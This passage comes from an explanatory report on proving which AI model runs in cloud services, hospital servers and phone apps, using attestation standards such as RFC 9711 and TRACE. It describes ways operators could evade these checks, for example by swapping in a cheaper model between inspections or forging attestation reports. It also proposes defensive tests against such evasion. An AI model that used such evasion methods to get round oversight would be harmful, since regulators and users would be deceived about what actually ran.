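Owners can also run their own checks with the Auditor app described by attestation.app, which lets one Android phone verify another. The app records the second phone's identity when the two are first paired and looks for changes at later checks, so the owner has to trust the phone at pairing. The check covers the operating system, so the owner still has to ask an app's developer which AI model it uses. If the owner installed an open-weight model, regulators may also have no provider to question. Ansari points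 out that running capable models on consumer hardware removes the central provider through which regulators would otherwise act.

More detailed evidence also makes people easier to track. Android's ID attestation can prove a phone's serial number or its IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. A test feature of Play Integrity lets a developer store three yes-or-no values for a device and read them even after the user reinstalls the app. To reduce tracking, many phones can share one "batch" signing key, so that a signature doesn't identify an individual phone. But if somebody steals the shared key, withdrawing it affects every uncompromised phone in the batch.

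Evidence about the model would also make users easier to identify. If a million phones were spread evenly over the 60 model files and 12 monthly security patches, each of the 720 combinations would have about 1,400 phones. An app that could read both values could narrow a user down to one of about 1,400 before using any other clue. If the evidence included the hash of a personal adapter, that hash alone would identify the phone.

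A phone could instead prove that its model is on the approved list without revealing which entry it matches. Google's *High assurance digital credentials on Android* sets similar goals for government-issued credentials, which should protect privacy and work offline. An issuer could check the phone's model and give the phone a credential stating only that the model passed. The credential would have to expire quickly because the phone might download a different model the next day. Each renewal would require a connection and another check.

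## Whether one set of requirements can cover all three settings

A hospital might use the same open-weight model through a cloud service, on its own server and in an app on its doctors' phones. A regulator could write one standard for all three settings or separate rules for each. It could also ask the same questions everywhere (which model is running, in which configuration, and how recent the evidence is) but accept different evidence in each setting.

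### The case for one standard

OPAQUE (2026), the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, argues that vendors are each developing their own records of what their systems ran, so customers will end up with records they can't compare. Suppose five kinds of machine produce evidence and 20 organisations need to check it. If each kind has its own format, every organisation needs a program for all five, which makes 100 programs to write and maintain. With a common format there are 25, one for each kind of machine and one for each organisation.

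A common standard also suits services that run in more than one setting. If a phone answers short questions itself and forwards long ones to a data centre, separate rules could allow the phone and the server to each comply without anyone having to show which one produced a given answer. Separate rules might also give a company a reason to move its model to the setting with the weakest requirements.

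TII (2026), an Abu Dhabi research institute that works with OPAQUE, adds that the basic question of what ran is the same everywhere. An organisation that runs a model on its own infrastructure knows where the computation happens but may still not know what ran.

### The Entity Attestation Token

A general format for attestation evidence already exists in RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), a proposed internet standard. A token is a signed set of claims about a device, a chip or a program, each with a name and a value. The RFC's simplest example contains a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, and the software's name and version.

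Identifying an AI model takes more than this, because anyone can enter any text as the software name. The "manifests" and "measurements" claims are more useful. The first holds descriptions written by the software's maker, and the second holds what the machine recorded, such as hashes of its files. For a model, the manifest could list the files the developer released, and the measurements could show which files the machine had. The verifier can then report the comparison with reference values as a success, a failure, not run or absent. The last two results distinguish a machine that never hashed its weights from one that passed.

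A token can also contain other tokens. A server could put its GPU's signed token inside its own, so that an attacker can't swap in a good token from a different GPU. Claims in the outer token don't apply to the inner one, so if the server reports that debugging is off, the verifier still has to check that it is off on the GPU.

RFC 9711 has no claim designed for the weights of an AI model, and it makes no claim mandatory. Receivers normally ignore claims they don't recognise. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while only one identified its model.

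Lundblade and colleagues chose this flexibility because they think no single set of claims can suit every use. They expect each industry to write a profile, a document that fixes the claims, signature methods and other options for one purpose. A profile for phones might require the make and model but forbid the serial number and location, to protect privacy. A "full" profile must be complete enough that any receiver following it can decode and verify every token from any sender following it, and check that the token is fresh. Nobody has to register a profile or get it approved, so writing one is easy. But companies could adopt the common format and still produce incompatible profiles.

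RFC 9711 is in use outside the group that wrote it. The Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has written a full profile of it that specifies which signing algorithm to use.

### TRACE and its backers

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies RFC 9711 to AI agents. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 and in August contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that hosts open-source projects. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains:

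- the model's provider, name and version, and a hash of its weights
- the type of protected hardware, and a measurement of the software running on it
- a hash of the policy the agent has to follow, and whether the system enforces it
- the sensitivity of the data
- the number of times the agent called other software, and a hash of those calls
- evidence of how somebody built the software
- the verifier's verdict, and the address of an entry in a transparency log

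The hash of the weights fills the gap in RFC 9711, but its usefulness depends on who calculated it. The sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. An agent that called this model through Anthropic's API would run on a different machine from the model, so it could only repeat a hash that Anthropic supplied. If the agent used an open-weight model on the same server, approved software there could hash the files, and anyone could compare the result with a hash of the published weights.

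The sample has no separate fields for the system prompt, number format or sampling settings, although the software measurement might cover some of these. It has a timestamp, which is enough for a record that an auditor reads later, but no nonce. A customer who wants to know which machine is answering now also needs a fresh challenge. The timestamp is from June 2025, a year before the date in the log entry's address. This is probably a mistake in an illustration, but a verifier that checked only the signature would still accept the sample.

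Version 0.1 supports Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's H100 and an option named after OPAQUE. It could therefore cover many cloud and hospital servers, but its platform list includes no phones or microcontrollers.

The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII as TRACE's developers. Its announcement said the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, so it is unclear who will host the work.

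There is little sign so far that anyone outside this group has adopted TRACE. Its software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts usually include automated and repeated installations. The August announcements name no outside organisation that produces or checks TRACE records. TII plans to test the standard in its own systems, but TII is one of the founders.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes another candidate besides TRACE, a signed format for an agent's messages, reasoning and calls to other software. Both record those calls, but an organisation could use the two together.

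Independent implementations would show whether TRACE works as a common standard. One team would build a machine that produces records, and another would write a verifier using only the published specification. The verifier should accept honest records and reject those with an altered weights hash, an old date or a withdrawn certificate. The teams would have to repeat the test on a phone before anyone could claim that the standard covers all three settings.

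### The case for separate rules

Physical access is one reason for separate rules. Accepting attestation everywhere would put too much trust in a hospital that can open its own server. But cloud operators can also reach their chips, so rejecting attestation wherever the operator has physical access would exclude useful evidence from the cloud.

Updates also arrive differently in each setting. A cloud provider can change the model for all its customers within minutes, without asking them. A hospital's staff install a new version after testing it, perhaps months later. A phone app's update spreads over days or weeks, and some owners never install it, so several versions may be in legitimate use at once. A rule that allowed only the latest version might be sensible in the cloud but would reject many phones running legitimate older versions.

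The consequences of a wrong verdict also vary by setting. Suppose one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm. A cloud service that checked 1,000 servers once a day would get a false alarm about every ten days, and could send its customers' requests to another server while an engineer investigated. A manufacturer that checked a million phones daily would get 100 false alarms a day, each affecting an owner who may have no other device. A missed substitution usually does more harm in the cloud, because one server running the wrong model can mislead thousands of people, while an altered phone usually misleads only its owner.

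Regulators may also have nobody to ask for help outside the cloud. Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies should keep records, verify what their customers do and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. No company is in a position to do this between a hospital and its own server, or between a person and a model on their phone. Ansari concludes from this and related work that a workable system must handle several kinds of deployment at once.

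These are good reasons to treat machines differently, but the differences don't exactly match the three settings. A hospital that keeps its server in a shared data centre, where its staff can't enter the room alone, is closer to a cloud customer than to a hospital with a server in its basement. A rule based on who can reach the hardware would suit this case better than one based on the word "on-premise".

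### One model in three places

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, is small enough to run in all three settings. Suppose a health regulator has approved it for summarizing clinic letters, and a doctor who reads the summaries wants to know which model wrote them.

A cloud company runs Meta's original 16-bit files, which take up about 16 GB. The hospital's staff made an 8-bit copy of about 8 GB for their own server. The phone app uses a 4-bit copy of about 4 GB, which its maker compiled for five families of chips. The same model therefore has seven valid sets of files, each with its own hash.

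**In the cloud**, the doctor's practice can run its own copy of the model and compare that copy's answers with the service's, as Karvonen and colleagues did with five hosts of this model. If the host also offers attestation that covers the weights, the practice can calculate the expected hash from Meta's files and check it before sending a letter. Meta can run the same checks as any other customer, but it has little extra power because it published the weights and so can't withhold a decryption key from a host that alters them.

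**In the hospital**, the doctor can't log in to the server. She could send it invented letters and compare the summaries with those from a trusted copy, but otherwise she depends on what the hospital's staff tell her. The regulator can visit and hash the file. If the staff recorded their software and settings, the regulator can also repeat the conversion from Meta's weights. The regulator can also resubmit letters that doctors have saved and compare the answers.

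**On the phone**, the doctor can find out little about the model, even though she owns the device. The operating system normally hides an app's private files from the owner, and if she bypassed that protection to read them, the phone could fail the security checks the app requires. She can switch off the network connection and ask for a summary. If one appears, the phone can answer by itself, although the app might use a different model when online.

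The app's maker could collect the model's hash from every phone in a signed message. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on those messages can test a sample of phones. If 1% of them have the wrong model, it needs to check 459 randomly chosen phones for a 99% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.99.

| Setting | Who is asking | What they can establish | Method | What they still have to trust |
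|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, ordinary API | Doctor | Whether there has been a large change, such as a different model | Comparing answers with a trusted copy | That the host treats test requests like any others |
| Cloud, attested service | Doctor | Whether the server loaded Meta's files | Recalculating the hash and checking the attestation | The chip makers, the serving software and the data centre's security |
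| Cloud | Meta | The same as any customer | The same methods | The same parties |
| Cloud | Regulator | Which files and routing rules the host was using when inspected | Inspection, records and replayed requests | That the host changes nothing between checks |
| Hospital | Doctor | Whether the answers fit the approved model | Invented letters and a trusted copy | The hospital's staff |
| Hospital | Meta | Which file the hospital reports, if it agrees to share this | A signed report from the server | The hospital, the chip makers and the server software |
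| Hospital | Regulator | Which file the server is using that day, and whether past answers fit it | Inspection, repeated conversion and replayed letters | The hospital's records, and that nobody interferes between visits |
| Phone | Doctor | Whether the phone can answer without a connection | Switching off the network | The app's maker |
| Phone | Meta | Which files the phones report, if the app's maker shares this | A hash in the app's signed messages | The app, the phone's maker and the attestation service |
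| Phone | Regulator | Which models a sample of phones is using | Testing phones, with a list of valid files | That the sample is representative and the phones don't change afterwards |

A cryptographic proof would be equally convincing in all three places, but a phone would probably be far too slow to produce one.

### What can be the same everywhere

Hashes and signatures work the same way on all three machines, and one program could check the signatures on all their tokens. RFC 9334's roles also apply to all three, although different parties fill them. The doctor is the relying party when she checks a cloud server, but her phone is the attester when it reports to the app's maker.

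"Which model" can also mean the same thing in all three settings if the rules separate its different senses. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (the model with a system prompt and permissions) and the workload (one running copy of the software). The weights stay the same until somebody retrains them, the agent's settings may change with each task, and a workload may last only minutes. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a workload's credential authenticates "the container and not the content", so it can't replace a hash of the weights.

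Other requirements can't be identical:

- **Valid files.** A rule that accepted only the hash of Meta's original files would reject the hospital's server and every phone. Evidence about a converted copy has to link it to the original. If w₀ is Meta's version and w₁ the copy in use, the record needs H(w₀), H(w₁) and evidence of the conversion. The sample TRACE record has room for only one hash of the weights. The regulator would also have to test the converted copies.

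- **Freshness.** A cloud server could easily meet the five-minute limit in Germany's guidelines for identity wallets, but a doctor who spent six hours visiting patients without a phone signal would be outside it for 355 of the 360 minutes. If the regulator extended the limit to a day for everyone, a cloud company could pass a check each morning and run a cheaper model until the next one.

- **Physical protection.** The same signed report is stronger evidence when somebody independent controls access to the machine.

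- **Access for testing.** Anyone with an account can test the cloud service, and a regulator can buy phones, but testing the hospital's server requires its permission or a legal power to enter.

### Common claims with different evidence

A regulator could require the same facts from every machine in the Llama example and decide separately what evidence to accept for each fact, since neither a single standard nor three unrelated sets of rules fits the example very well. The facts would be the hashes of the original weights, the file in use and the configuration, and the time the machine measured them. The cloud server might have to answer a new challenge for every connection, while the phone could sign its answers and send the evidence when it next had a signal. The hospital might have to combine its server's reports with inspections and replayed letters.

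RFC 9711 could support this arrangement. It distinguishes when a machine creates a token from when the machine took the measurement it contains, which may be days earlier. It also has a claim that points to certifications, so a verifier could attach the regulator's approval to the result. But a token can't name a partial profile as the one it follows, so the regulator would need to put the common facts into three full profiles, one for each setting.

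The main danger is that similar-looking records may differ greatly in strength. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of security, and some machines may protect their signing keys with ordinary software alone. A hash typed in by the hospital's administrator could look the same as one measured by protected hardware. Each record should therefore include how the machine obtained the hash and who could have interfered with it. The relying party also needs to know the verifier's policy, since a verifier may change claims or add its own before passing them on.

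A trial with secret substitutions would test whether the different kinds of evidence are good enough. With the operators' agreement, the regulator would replace the approved model in some cloud services, hospitals and phones without telling the people who check them. It would measure how many replacements the checkers found and how quickly. If they found replacements within minutes in the cloud but took months in hospitals, hospitals would need stricter rules, and the common record would not be showing an important difference between the settings.

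The case for special hospital rules depends partly on how easily a server's owner can forge an attestation report. Independent laboratories could test this by giving skilled teams unlimited physical access to new server chips and having them try to extract the signing keys. If the teams repeatedly failed, there would be less reason to treat the hospital's attestation differently from the cloud's, but there would be more reason if one succeeded cheaply.

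It is still unclear whether verifiers can keep up with all the valid files for phones. A manufacturer could test this by publishing a signed list of those files for a year and counting how many unaltered phones failed the check after each update. If nearly all passed, phones could use the same kind of model hash as servers. If thousands failed after every release, regulators would do better to rely on the manufacturer's records and test a sample of phones.
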